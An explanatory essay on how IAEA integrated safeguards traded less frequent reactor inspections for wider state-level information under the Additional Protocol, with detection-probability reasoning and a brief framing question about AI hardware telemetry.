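# Trading inspection frequency for broader information in IAEA integrated safeguards, and whether AI hardware telemetry could support the same trade

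## What determined how often IAEA inspectors came before integrated safeguards?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to civilian nuclear facilities to check that governments are not using the material there for weapons, and it calls these checks safeguards. Until the start of this century, inspectors followed a timetable that depended mostly on what material a site held and very little on what the agency knew about the country. From 2001, the agency began to inspect less often in states where it had gathered wider information and found no sign of diverted or hidden material. It named this arrangement integrated safeguards. The same exchange of visits for information might in principle work for data centres that run artificial intelligence, whose chips could transmit data about their use, but in both settings the case for fewer visits depends on the purpose of the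 visits.

### What a state takes on

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states and obliges every other member to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The IAEA's Board of Governors adopted the model text for these agreements in 1971. Each agreement places all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities under IAEA verification.

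*Deterring Nuclear Proliferation* (Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues, 2019), a textbook from Brookhaven National Laboratory, describes how safeguards work in practice. The state runs a national system of accounts for its nuclear material. It gives the IAEA the design of each facility, reports what material arrives, leaves and remains, and admits inspectors, who compare the reports with the operator's books and with the material itself. These measures do not cover uranium in mines and ore mills. Full safeguards begin once the uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich, which means increasing its share of the fissile isotope uranium-235.

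The agreement also requires the IAEA to keep routine inspections to the minimum that effective checking allows. For each facility, the IAEA negotiates an attachment that fixes the instruments, the places inspectors may go and the frequency of their visits. A government that meant to cheat would therefore know most of the inspection programme in advance, although the IAEA may make some routine inspections without notice. The stated aim is the timely detection of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, and deterrence through the risk of early detection. The agreement gives no number for "timely" or "significant", but the IAEA later set both, which determined the inspection timetable.

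### Accountancy, seals and cameras at one reactor

The light water reactor, by far the most common power reactor, is among the easier facilities to safeguard. A large one holds about 100 tonnes of uranium in metal fuel assemblies about five metres long, and its operator replaces about 30 tonnes a year. The fuel removed each year contains 200 to 300 kg of plutonium, which formed from uranium in the reactor. The operator stores this fuel under water in a pond, which receives most of the safeguards effort.

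Material accountancy is bookkeeping for this stock:

Material unaccounted for = beginning inventory + receipts − shipments − ending inventory

At a light water reactor, the amount of nuclear material unaccounted for should be zero, because inspectors count whole fuel assemblies, read their serial numbers and look for the faint glow that irradiated fuel produces in water. At plants that process powders and liquids, it is never zero, because every measurement has some error. The extreme case is Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, designed to process fuel containing about eight tonnes of plutonium a year. Rosenthal and colleagues report that measurement error there can hardly be reduced below 1%, or about 80 kg of plutonium a year.

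An inspector's count establishes only what was present that day, so inspectors use seals and cameras to keep it valid between visits. An IAEA booklet (1985) describes the usual arrangement. Inspectors seal the shield above the reactor vessel, so that nobody can reach the core without breaking the seal, and install automatic cameras at the pond. Spent assemblies can leave only in a large, heavy container, which the cameras should record. If the seal is intact and the film shows no unexplained container, the last count is still valid. The IAEA calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". If the lighting fails or something blocks the lens, the record is broken and inspectors have to verify the inventory again, which takes two or three extra days of work.

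The booklet's model year for one such reactor has six visits. Three take place around the refuelling shutdown, when inspectors can see the fuel in the open core. In the other three, between shutdowns, they service the cameras, evaluate the film and audit the books. The six visits take 14 to 16 person-days, and the agreement allows up to 50 a year at a reactor. A person-day is one inspector with access to a facility during one day, for at most eight hours, though the IAEA cautioned that it might be a brief call to change a film or a full day's work. Across all facilities under safeguards in 1982, the IAEA had agreed with states on about a quarter of the 43,000 person-days that such limits permitted, so the legal maximum seldom constrained inspections.

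### How the goals became a timetable

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making one nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. It is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, and 10 tonnes for natural uranium. The fuel that one large light water reactor discharges in a year holds at least 25 significant quantities of plutonium.

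Some specialists think the figures are too high. Rosenthal and colleagues cite Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine, who argued in 1995 that a technically capable state could make a nuclear explosive with 1 to 3 kg of plutonium. They also cite a 2001 United States Department of Energy document that said 4 kg would hypothetically be enough. The IAEA uses the figure to plan sampling and does not treat smaller losses as harmless, but a lower figure would have required more measurement everywhere.

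The timeliness goal is the target time within which the IAEA should detect the diversion of a significant quantity. It follows roughly the time a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon:

- One month for unirradiated direct-use material, such as separated plutonium, fresh fuel containing plutonium, or highly enriched uranium. None of these needs further enrichment or time in a reactor.
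- Three months for irradiated direct-use material, above all the plutonium in spent fuel. A state would first have to separate it chemically from intensely radioactive waste, a step called reprocessing.
- One year for indirect-use material, meaning natural and low-enriched uranium and thorium, which still needs enrichment or irradiation.

In 1985 the IAEA acknowledged that these goals reflected its resources as well as conversion times. It estimated the conversion time for metallic plutonium at seven to ten days, yet its goal for unirradiated plutonium was four weeks. The one-year goal for low-enriched uranium dates from a period when most enrichment plants used gaseous diffusion, a process that is slow to switch to producing weapons-grade uranium. Rosenthal and colleagues note that the goal would be much shorter with today's centrifuges.

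To meet the goal of noticing missing spent fuel within three months, inspectors must visit the reactor four times a year. The model plan provides for this with one refuelling inspection and three interim visits. This is more often than fuel movements alone would require, since operators move fuel mainly at refuelling, every one to two years. With a one-year goal, one inspection a year might be enough, and the IAEA later adopted that goal for states that qualified.

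Other facilities had other rhythms. The figures below come from the 1985 booklet, before the IAEA had put its rules into their final form.

| Facility | Main concern | Visits a year | Person-days a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light water reactor | Plutonium in spent fuel | 6 | 14–16 |
| Large reactor refuelled while running | Plutonium in spent fuel | up to 12 | 40–50 |
| Small research reactor | Less than one significant quantity on site | 1 | 1–3 |
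| Large critical assembly | Unirradiated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | up to 24 | 170–280 |

A critical assembly is an experimental reactor core that runs at almost no power. A few of the large ones hold hundreds of significant quantities in small pieces that staff can handle safely and constantly rearrange. Such a site could take more than ten times the inspection effort of a commercial power station. Reactors that refuel while running have the same three-month goal as light water reactors, but they also take more inspection effort because inspectors cannot seal the core and must maintain cameras and counters along the fuel's path.

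By the late 1980s the IAEA had gathered these practices into the Safeguards Criteria, rules specifying how often and how thoroughly inspectors should inspect each type of facility and each type and quantity of material. According to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), the Criteria set three levels for the probability of detecting a diversion: low (20%), medium (50%) and high (90%). The level depended on the material and the purpose of the inspection, and was higher for direct-use material.

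An example in the Brookhaven textbook shows how the required detection probability affects an inspector's workload. A store holds forty cans with about 2 kg of plutonium in each, and the state has emptied four of them, removing one significant quantity. An inspector who opens eighteen cans at random has a (22 × 21 × 20 × 19) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37), or about 8%, chance of missing all four empty ones, which meets the high goal. By the same calculation, seven cans are enough for the medium goal and three for the low one. If the state refills the emptied cans with something of equal weight, the inspector has to use a radiation detector. Detecting a small removal from every can takes more exact and slower measurements. Detection probabilities therefore did much to determine how long each visit lasted, while timeliness goals determined the number of visits.

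### The hidden plant in the plan

A three-month deadline for spent fuel makes sense only if a reprocessing plant is ready to receive the fuel. Most states had declared no such plant, but the IAEA planned as if they might have one. It explained in 2014 that its timeliness goals rested on the assumption that it could not rule out a state's technical capability to process diverted material into weapons-usable form. Rosenthal and colleagues write that planners treated even a state with no declared reprocessing plant as able to extract plutonium from spent fuel and build a weapon with it.

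They made this assumption about every state. The IAEA compared this to airport security, which has to treat every bag as if it might contain something forbidden, without suspecting any particular passenger. Uniform rules also protected the agency from charges of discrimination and made its inspectors easier to train. The agreements allowed it to consider the character of a state's nuclear industry, and in 1983 it began to study wider use of that provision. But the goals and model approaches stayed the same for every state, so inspectors visited a country with only a few power reactors every quarter in case it had an undeclared plant, even though it probably did not.

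The IAEA's 1985 booklet stated that the agency's founding Statute did not allow it to search for clandestine nuclear activity in member states. It could only verify that no material flowed between the facilities it inspected and any the state had concealed. West Germany and Japan held that the agreements covered only declared material, while the United States argued that "all" material in the agreements included whatever a state had hidden. In the early 1980s the IAEA moved towards the American view by starting to look for undeclared production inside declared plants, such as production of highly enriched uranium at a centrifuge plant licensed for reactor fuel. Undeclared activity elsewhere in a country remained outside its routine work.

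The IAEA could not tell whether a hidden reprocessing plant existed, so it inspected often to try to notice missing fuel before such a plant could finish processing it. This works against a government that takes material from declared stocks, but not against one with its own secret supply, which has no need to touch those stocks.

### Iraq

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement and received routine inspections. After the 1991 Gulf War, a United Nations Security Council resolution gave the IAEA almost unlimited access, and the agency uncovered a nuclear weapon programme it had not previously detected. Hans Blix, then its Director General, told a US Senate committee that the enrichment work alone cost in the billion-dollar range. Some of this work took place at the Tuwaitha research centre, in buildings next to those where inspectors regularly worked. Iraqi scientists there had also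 separated plutonium from uranium they had irradiated without reporting it. Other sites were unknown to the agency.

The failure at Tuwaitha had little to do with how often inspectors came. Routine inspections gave access only to the declared locations within the centre, so even weekly visits would not have let inspectors into the rest of the site. Rosenthal and colleagues write that nobody has detected or reported a meaningful diversion of declared material from facilities under safeguards. That may mean the visits deterred governments, or that those who wanted a weapon preferred to build in secret. We can't tell which from this record, but Iraq showed the planners in Vienna that building in secret was a real possibility.

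Inspections at declared sites could expose something undeclared if inspectors measured the right things and had other information to compare with the results, as North Korea showed. In 1992, soon after its safeguards agreement came into force, IAEA analysis of plutonium and environmental samples (traces of material wiped from surfaces) indicated that the country had reprocessed more fuel than it had declared. American satellite images then pointed to two undeclared structures, probably stores for the reprocessing waste. The Board confirmed in 1992 that safeguards covered all nuclear material, declared or not, and in 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that gives the IAEA more information and wider access.

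### The price of an inspector's day

The new work required staff, but the budget stayed roughly flat. Rosenthal and colleagues describe the pressures around 1997: limits on spending, a large volume of new declarations to read and verify, long-standing complaints from states about the burden of inspection, and a forecast of many more facilities. Non-nuclear-weapon states had also made clear that they would not accept new duties simply added to their existing ones.

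The nuclear industry grew more slowly than forecast, but the number of facilities under safeguards still rose by 15% between 1999 and 2016. In the five years to 2014, the IAEA counted 14% more nuclear material under safeguards and 136 additional facilities and other locations. The Criteria required quarterly visits to every new reactor, regardless of what the agency knew about the state. In 1999, power reactors accounted for 45% of all inspection effort.

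## What must a state disclose before the IAEA reduces its visits?

The quarterly reactor visits guarded against a reprocessing plant that a state might have hidden. Before giving them up, the IAEA needed a way to judge whether such a plant existed, and a state's accounts of its declared material helped little. The Additional Protocol therefore covers the research, specialised factories, ore, imported equipment and buildings that a hidden programme would need. Joining is voluntary, but Rockwood (2018) points out in *Evaluation of the Impact of the Model Additional Protocol on Non-Nuclear-Weapon States* that a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement must accept all of the measures or none.

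### What the state declares

The model text lists a dozen kinds of information that a state must disclose (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). The table shows those most relevant to undeclared activity and the grounds on which inspectors may visit the related locations.

| What the state declares | When | Grounds for a visit |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material | Within 180 days, then by 15 May each year | A question or inconsistency |
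| Every building on each nuclear site, with a map | Within 180 days, then by 15 May each year | Selective checks, without prior suspicion |
| Manufacture of listed equipment, such as centrifuge parts | Within 180 days, then by 15 May each year | A question or inconsistency |
| Uranium mines and ore mills | Within 180 days, then by 15 May each year | Selective checks, without prior suspicion |
| Exports of specified equipment and non-nuclear material | Every quarter, within 60 days of its end | A question or inconsistency, at the place of use in the importing state |
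| Plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years | Within 180 days, then by 15 May each year | None |

Research is on the list because a state can develop centrifuges, or the columns that separate plutonium, to an advanced level before putting any nuclear material into them, and accountancy detects nothing until there is material to count. To decide what to report, officials can use two questions from the IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations Pursuant to Articles* (2004). Would the research have a direct application if it succeeded, and would that application help to develop a nuclear process such as enrichment, fuel fabrication or reprocessing? A state must therefore declare a laboratory's measurements of chemical reaction rates for a new reprocessing method, but not similar chemistry that aims to recover a medical isotope.

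The guidelines contain sample entries for an invented country, Ruritania. One describes a government laboratory's study of whether a laser method for separating stable isotopes could also enrich uranium. It gives the project number, funding source, address, building and expected end date. In the next year's declaration, Ruritania says it has extended a related engineering study by a year to assess every suitable laser on the market. An analyst who reads both entries knows which purchases and publications to expect from the laboratory, and would notice if the project disappeared from the declarations while the purchases continued.

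Each entry has a number, and officials who declare a project on a nuclear site also cite the number of the building that houses it. A country with five sites would normally begin with twelve such declarations. For private research that the state neither funds nor controls, the government need only make "every reasonable effort" to report, and only on enrichment, reprocessing and the processing of certain wastes.

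Under the Protocol, the state reports where its mines and ore mills are, whether they are working, how much they could produce and how much the country produced in total, but these sites remain outside ordinary nuclear material accountancy. The state also reports each place that holds more than ten tonnes of uranium not yet pure enough for fuel or enrichment. These figures let the IAEA ask whether the country mines more uranium than its declared plants could use or its traders sell.

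The export reports are useful because two governments know about the same sale. The exporting state reports what was sold, how much, and where the buyer intends to use it. If the IAEA asks, the importing state has 60 days to confirm. A government buying equipment for a secret plant would have to buy from a smuggler or hope that the seller's government did not report the sale.

Only one item concerns day-to-day operations at declared facilities. It can include crane movements, transfers of empty fuel containers or maintenance schedules, and the state supplies it only where it has agreed on the details with the IAEA. Everything in the table concerns what the state might be doing elsewhere or might be able to do later.

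### Access beyond the declared material

Complementary access lets inspectors visit places that ordinary inspections do not cover. The Protocol forbids inspectors from verifying the declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so these visits cannot become a second set of regularly scheduled inspections. At nuclear sites, mines and ore mills, inspectors may make selective visits to check that nothing undeclared is there. At a research laboratory or factory elsewhere, they may visit only to resolve a question about the declarations or an inconsistency in them.

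The IAEA must normally give at least 24 hours' written notice, stating its reasons and planned activities. Inspectors visiting a site for a routine inspection or to check a facility's design can ask to see any other place on that site at two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. At Tuwaitha, the Protocol would have let inspectors into the neighbouring buildings the same day, and two hours would probably have been too little time to remove heavy equipment.

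Once inside, inspectors may look around, measure radiation and take environmental samples. State officials may accompany them but may not delay them. The state can also propose limits on what inspectors see at a sensitive location, provided the IAEA can still establish that nothing undeclared is there. This arrangement is called managed access.

The IAEA's right of entry is weakest at locations the state has not declared. The IAEA may name any location in the country, but only to take environmental samples. If the state cannot provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA at adjacent locations or by other means. A secret plant would most likely be at an undeclared location, so the IAEA must find a reason to choose that location before it can send anyone.

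Environmental sampling works because plants that process uranium or plutonium leave microscopic particles on surfaces, and cleaning seldom removes all of them. Laboratories can measure the isotopes in a particle to determine, for example, whether the uranium is enriched and to what level. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes a network of 26 qualified laboratories in addition to the agency's own near Vienna. Some are improving methods for estimating the age of uranium particles, which could help test a government's claim that the traces come from an old, abandoned experiment.

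### How analysts look for contradictions

A state evaluation group of staff from the IAEA's Department of Safeguards examines all this information for each country. The group checks whether the declarations agree with one another, then compares them with inspection results, laboratory analyses and data from monitoring equipment. It also uses trade information, commercial satellite images and open sources, including scientific papers. Machine-learning software helps collect and sort the open-source material. Other governments may also supply information, a practice some states later disputed.

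The IAEA collects a modest number of images and samples for a system that covers most of the world. In 2025 it acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images and collected nearly 1,000 samples, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Its inspectors carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications that year, across 191 states. If the images were spread evenly, each state would get about fifteen. The IAEA has no reason to spread them evenly, but its analysts cannot watch every industrial estate, so they depend on other information to decide which sites to image.

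In a hypothetical case, an analyst studying an image of a nuclear research centre in June notices a hall that is missing from the site map. The map, which the state sent by 15 May, covers the previous calendar year, so a hall built this February would not have to appear on it yet. To check when the hall was built, she orders older images. If they show it standing two years earlier, the state has left it out of two annual declarations.

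She then checks the site boundary, because the state draws it. If the hall stands just outside it, the IAEA can ask who uses the hall and what they do there, but the state need only make every reasonable effort to answer. Meanwhile her colleagues search for anything else connected with the address. They might find that another government reported selling enrichment equipment to it, or that scientists who work there published papers on uranium chemistry that match no declared project. Either finding would make a simple drawing error a less likely explanation.

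The IAEA next asks the state for an explanation. It may not draw any conclusion until the state has had a chance to respond, and it normally has to wait for the answer before requesting access, unless delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. Suppose the state replies that the hall stores furniture. Because the hall is on the site, inspectors can enter at 24 hours' notice, look around and take wipe samples from surfaces. If they find furniture and the samples are clean, the state only needs to correct its map. If the samples contain enriched uranium, the state will have to explain that as well.

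The analyst started with a building and then asked only what the state might have left out. None of these steps depends on catching a diversion from declared stocks. But if the government had put the same equipment in an ordinary warehouse in a distant town, the analyst would have had no site map to compare with the image and might never have looked there.

### The broader conclusion

When an evaluation reveals no unresolved problem, the IAEA can draw the broader conclusion, its finding that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities. For a state without it, the IAEA can usually say only that *declared* material remained in peaceful activities. Cooley, in *Integrated Safeguards*, a 2001 paper from the IAEA's Department of Safeguards, set out the conditions that apply once a state's Protocol is in force:

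- The state has met the requirements of its safeguards agreement and its Protocol on time.
- The IAEA has carried out the necessary checks on declared material, found no indication of diversion and concluded that none took place.
- The IAEA has evaluated the state as a whole on all available information, and has satisfactorily resolved any questions and inconsistencies.
- The IAEA has used complementary access as necessary.

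Cooley stressed that a Protocol's entry into force was not enough to change inspections. The IAEA also had to receive the state's information, test it and find the answers satisfactory. In 2000, the IAEA drew the conclusion for seven states. Another twelve had the same two agreements in force, but the IAEA had not progressed far enough in evaluating them, so their inspections stayed the same.

The conclusion rests on finding "no indication" of diversion or of undeclared material or activities, and the value of that finding depends on how likely the evaluation was to detect them. Suppose an analyst initially puts the chance of a hidden programme at 5%. If the evaluation would expose such a programme half the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 2.6%. If it would expose one nine times out of ten, the chance falls to about 0.5%. Cooley gave no detection probability, and it would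 be hard to estimate because nobody has a list of the hidden programmes that evaluators missed. The IAEA claims "credible assurance", which is weaker than proof.

The broader conclusion also does not cover a government's intentions. A state can have it while operating enrichment plants and employing people who could build a weapon, as long as it declares its activities and keeps its material in peaceful use. The rules allow this capability, and the state's ten-year plans and research declarations help the IAEA track it.

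Finding no warning signs is also not enough if inspectors could not do their work. For 2025, the IAEA again could not draw the broader conclusion for Ukraine because conditions beyond the government's control prevented inspectors from verifying some declared material. The IAEA had found nothing there to suggest a proliferation concern, according to the European Union's statement to the Board's June meeting, *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* (2026).

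The IAEA has to renew the conclusion every year, since a state can put up a building, start a project or import equipment at any time. Rasheed (2026) reports in *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* that the United Arab Emirates has now received it for a fourth year. To renew it, the IAEA must keep inspecting declared material, evaluating new information and using complementary access where it needs to. Cooley mentioned provisional guidelines that set different levels of complementary access for first drawing the conclusion and for reaffirming it. If the IAEA could not reaffirm the conclusion, it might bring back the earlier inspections.

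The IAEA can inspect a state less often once it has drawn the broader conclusion for that state. For 2024, it did so for 75 of the 137 states that had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, including Morocco for the first time. Another 45 states were ineligible because they had the agreement without the Protocol. The number with the conclusion was still 75 for 2025, as the European Union noted, and the IAEA was still evaluating 63 other states that had both agreements. Almost half of the states with the Protocol in force therefore lacked the conclusion.

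### The wait and the extra work

The Protocol sets deadlines for declarations but not for the broader conclusion, and the time needed to reach it varies widely. Bringing a Protocol into force can itself take years. Sweden, which had volunteered to test some of the measures before the Board approved them, signed in 1998 and ratified in 2000, but did not apply the Protocol until April 2004, when every European Union member and the European Commission had ratified. A state's first declarations are due within 180 days of entry into force, and the evaluation continues until the IAEA has resolved its questions. The IAEA can put integrated safeguards into effect only after it has drawn the broader conclusion, using a state-level approach that fits the inspections to that country.

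Australia was the quickest state to reach integrated safeguards, which the IAEA began to apply there provisionally in January 2001, less than four years after the Board approved the model Protocol. Many other states have waited much longer. Rockwood counted 127 non-nuclear-weapon states implementing a Protocol at the end of 2017. Only 75 states had the broader conclusion for 2025, so at least 52 of those 127 lacked it eight years later, though a few may have held it and lost it. These counts do not show whether the others were slow to provide information, had questions they could not settle, or were waiting for the IAEA's evaluators.

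Cooley warned that the IAEA's costs in a state would rise after the Protocol entered into force, because inspectors had to keep the old timetable while also carrying out the new measures. After the IAEA draws its broader conclusion about the state, savings on less sensitive material should "at least partially offset" the cost of evaluating information, following up questions and making complementary access visits. A state therefore discloses more and receives more visits at first, expecting fewer visits later but with no guaranteed date for the reduction.

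Rockwood, at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, surveyed 20 states about their experience with both agreements. The states ranged from countries with extensive fuel cycles to some with almost no nuclear activity. Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, also took part. Every participant reported difficulties and extra work, especially at the start, even those with very little to declare. Governments had to change laws and regulations so they could collect the information. They also had to train officials and plant operators, and explain the new duties to research institutions.

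Participants reported that other organisations needed more money and staff, as did the national safeguards authority to a lesser extent. This fits what the declarations cover. An authority that keeps accounts of uranium and plutonium already has those figures, but it may never have dealt with a university engineering department or a company that makes centrifuge parts.

Almost all the states, and Euratom, said IAEA visits had become less frequent, although the frequency rose and fell with the state's nuclear activities. Participants judged the benefits greater than the difficulties. They also mentioned benefits unrelated to inspections, such as better export controls and closer cooperation between government bodies. Euratom said the wider information allowed it to plan its safeguards work strategically.

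These answers are good evidence about the burden, since the officials who replied had done the work, but weaker evidence that the trade is worthwhile in general. Rockwood surveyed only states that had already accepted the Protocol, which left out governments that had judged it too demanding. The Swedish regulator that paid for the survey had long supported the Protocol and hoped the findings would encourage more countries to join. The reported fall in visits also combines the effects of the Protocol, the broader conclusion and integrated safeguards. On Cooley's account, a state with only the Protocol should have seen more visits.

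## Why would knowing more about a state justify fewer visits to its reactors?

The fall in visits that Rockwood's respondents described follows from an argument about reprocessing. The argument appears in outline in the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (2000), a report to member states, and Cooley gave a more technical version a year later. It runs as follows:

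1. Spent fuel is no use for a weapon as it stands. A state that takes some must reprocess it, turn the plutonium into metal and shape the metal into parts.
2. The three-month goal for spent fuel assumed that the state had more than a hidden reprocessing plant: its staff had also tested the processes, and had built and tested the weapon's non-nuclear parts.
3. If the IAEA has good evidence that no such plant exists, a state that took fuel today would probably have to build one before it could use the fuel. Missing fuel is then less urgent to detect.
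4. Inspectors can therefore check the fuel less often.

The IAEA treated removing declared fuel and running a hidden reprocessing plant as two steps on one route to a weapon. A state taking that route has to do both, so the IAEA can catch it by detecting either one. More effort spent looking for the plant can therefore make up for less spent watching the fuel.

How soon a state could use fuel missing from a reactor's storage pond depends on what exists elsewhere in the country. Even a perfect camera record of the pond would show only whether the fuel was still there, so this argument doesn't require better information about the reactor.

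### The new goals

| Material | Old goal | Goal under integrated safeguards | Work left for the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spent fuel | 3 months | 1 year | Reprocess behind heavy shielding, make metal, shape it |
| Fresh mixed-oxide fuel | 1 month | 3 months | Separate the plutonium, make metal, shape it |
| Separated plutonium, highly enriched uranium | 1 month | No change proposed | Make metal if necessary, shape it |

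The argument supports a longer goal for spent fuel, but not one year specifically. Cooley gave two further reasons for choosing one year: it matched the yearly inventory check, which the IAEA meant to keep anyway, and the savings were "an important consideration". Light water reactors that did not use mixed-oxide fuel took about 20% of all inspection effort in 2000. One year was therefore partly an administrative choice, and nobody derived it from an estimate of how long a state without a reprocessing plant would need to build one.

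For these reactors, the IAEA proposed to drop the routine quarterly inspections and the permanent cameras. According to Cooley, the cameras were expensive to buy and replace, sometimes broke down, and produced recordings that took a lot of work to review and were not always conclusive. Instead, inspectors would verify the inventory once a year, put temporary cameras over the open core during refuelling, seal the core until the next refuelling, and make a few unannounced inspections. The IAEA also required that its inspectors remain able to re-establish the full inventory within the old three-month period, so that they could return to the earlier standard if doubts arose about a state.

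Insp requirements for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium were relaxed far less, because a state that diverts these materials doesn't need a reprocessing plant. Evidence that it has no such plant therefore doesn't lengthen the time it would need to make a weapon. The IAEA estimates that making weapon parts takes only one to three weeks, even when the material starts as a chemical compound. Cooley did not propose a longer timeliness goal for either material and said only that the IAEA might look for more efficient ways to verify them.

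At plants that process plutonium in bulk, measurement uncertainty is a further difficulty, and knowing more about the rest of the country does not reduce it. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) considers a reprocessing plant that takes in 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, with a measurement uncertainty of 1%. The smallest loss that accountancy could be expected to detect there with 95% confidence is 246 kg of plutonium, more than 30 significant quantities.

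Fresh mixed-oxide fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides, falls in between. A state would have to separate the plutonium first, and Cooley argued that the IAEA was now better able to detect such work. But Kuperman and colleagues call the chemistry relatively straightforward, because fresh fuel is not highly radioactive. A plant that needs little shielding should also be easier to hide, so the case for relaxing this goal is weaker than it is for spent fuel. The proposal would end monthly inspections at reactors that use mixed-oxide fuel. The fresh assemblies would stay under seals or cameras from arrival until loading, and the IAEA would check them every three months, either by visiting or by reviewing data sent from the instruments.

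The IAEA presented the Conceptual Framework for Integrated Safeguards to its Board in March 2002, after three years of work with member states and outside experts. The IAEA described it as a collection of elements, which included an overall objective, basic principles, model approaches for each type of facility, a method for designing an approach to a whole state, and written guidance for inspectors. The principles required the IAEA to cover every plausible route to weapon material, to keep accountancy as a fundamental measure, and to pursue the same technical objectives in all states with comparable obligations, a promise that some governments later doubted. The Secretariat also aimed to keep total costs level in the long run, although the Director General told the Board that safeguards must not be "compromised by financial constraint".

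### How good must the new information be?

Suppose a state with a hidden plant needs two months to turn spent fuel into weapon parts, the midpoint of the IAEA's estimate of one to three months. Suppose also that the state removes the fuel at a random time, and that any inspector who visits afterwards will notice it is missing.

With quarterly visits, the state finishes before the inspectors return if it acts in the first month after a visit, which happens in one case out of three. With annual visits, it finishes first if it acts in any of the first ten months, or in five cases out of six. If the conversion time is no longer than the gap between visits, the general rule is:

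Chance that the next visit comes too late = 1 − (conversion time ÷ time between visits)

The danger also depends on the probability that a hidden plant exists, which is P₁ before the IAEA has the wider information and P₂ afterwards. The joint risk is P₁ × 1/3 under the old schedule and P₂ × 5/6 under the new one. For the joint risk not to rise, P₂ must be at most 40% of P₁, because (1/3) ÷ (5/6) = 0.4.

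To achieve that, the IAEA's evaluation would have to detect a hidden plant at least three times out of five. If it detected only half of all such plants, the change would slightly raise the joint risk on this route. If it detected nine out of ten, the joint risk would fall to a quarter of its old level, even with three fewer visits.

The answer is sensitive to the conversion time:

| Conversion time | Quarterly visits too late | Annual visits too late | P₂ must fall to this share of P₁ |
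|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 89% | 97% | 91% |
| 1 month | 67% | 92% | 73% |
| 2 months | 33% | 83% | 40% |
| 3 months | 0% | 75% | 0% |

Quarterly visits usually come too late to catch a state that can convert the material very fast, so the IAEA loses little by giving them up. If conversion takes the full three months, the visits always come in time, and the IAEA would have to rule out a hidden plant completely to make up for losing them. The trade is therefore easiest to defend where the old visits were least useful. For fresh mixed-oxide fuel with a conversion time of three weeks, moving from monthly to quarterly checks requires P₂ to fall to about 39% of P₁, almost the same as for spent fuel with a conversion time of two months.

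The wider information may also expose a programme that runs on its own secret uranium. Reactor visits would never catch such a programme, and the calculation leaves out this benefit.

It also assumes that the state acts at a random time, which a government planning a weapon would not do. If inspectors kept to a fixed timetable, the state would remove the fuel the day after they left. With a two-month conversion time, it would finish a month before the next quarterly visit, or ten months before the next annual one. Under either schedule, inspectors would always discover the loss after the state had its weapon parts.

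If a government plans ahead, three extra visits on known dates do not raise the chance of timely detection unless conversion takes at least three months. Unpredictable visits can raise it, because the government cannot count on any two-month period passing without one. The trade therefore had to include unpredictable visits.

### Following the whole path to a weapon

The 2000 argument linked two activities, taking fuel and reprocessing it. The IAEA later developed a method called acquisition path analysis, which extends this reasoning to every route a state might use to acquire material for a nuclear weapon. The agency explained the method to its Board in 2014, in the supplementary document on state-level safeguards.

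Analysts begin with the state's facilities, material and technical skills. They work out each technically plausible path by which the state could obtain material suitable for a weapon, and divide each path into steps. For each step, they set a technical objective, which is something the IAEA should be able to detect, and choose measures to meet it. They do not consider how the state would build the weapon itself or judge whether its government wants one.

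For one spent-fuel path, the IAEA gave this example:

| Step | What the IAEA wants to detect | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Take spent fuel from a declared reactor | Missing fuel assemblies | Accountancy, inspections |
| Reprocess it in the hot cell of a declared research reactor | Reprocessing that the state has not declared | Checks of the facility's design, inspections |
| Turn the plutonium into metal | Undeclared conversion anywhere in the state | Open-source information, complementary access where the Protocol allows it |

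A hot cell is a shielded room where staff handle radioactive objects by remote control. In this example, the reprocessing would take place in a hot cell at a declared site, so inspectors can visit the room. In another of the IAEA's examples, a state takes uranium from a declared conversion plant, makes it into targets at a secret workshop, irradiates the targets in a declared research reactor, and extracts the plutonium at a secret plant. Inspectors already visit the sites of the first and third steps.

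The IAEA then gives each objective a priority, which helps determine how often and how thoroughly inspectors check. The priority depends on how capable the state is of following the path, how close the material is to weapon use, how well the IAEA can address the objective, and how many paths share it. A reactor in a country with hot cells and experienced plutonium chemists might therefore deserve more attention than an identical reactor in a country with neither, whereas under the Safeguards Criteria the IAEA would have inspected both on the same timetable.

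The IAEA had already used path analysis in the 1980s to write the Criteria, by studying how someone might take material from each type of facility. But the Criteria recorded only the resulting activities, not the objectives behind them, so inspectors concentrated on completing the list. Even in the 53 states that had integrated safeguards by 2014, checks at declared facilities rested mainly on the Criteria, with adjustments for the broader conclusion. The IAEA planned to rework its approaches for these states around technical objectives.

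The earlier calculation is a simple example of the same method. If annual visits catch the missing fuel in time in one case out of six, and the evaluation exposes the plant in three cases out of five, the state evades both in one case out of three (5/6 × 2/5), the same rate as with quarterly visits alone. A path with more steps gives the IAEA more chances to detect the state's activity. But multiplying the probabilities assumes that the failures to detect are independent, and they may not be. A government skilled enough to keep a plant off every export record and satellite image may also be good at hiding missing fuel.

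### How fast could a state work?

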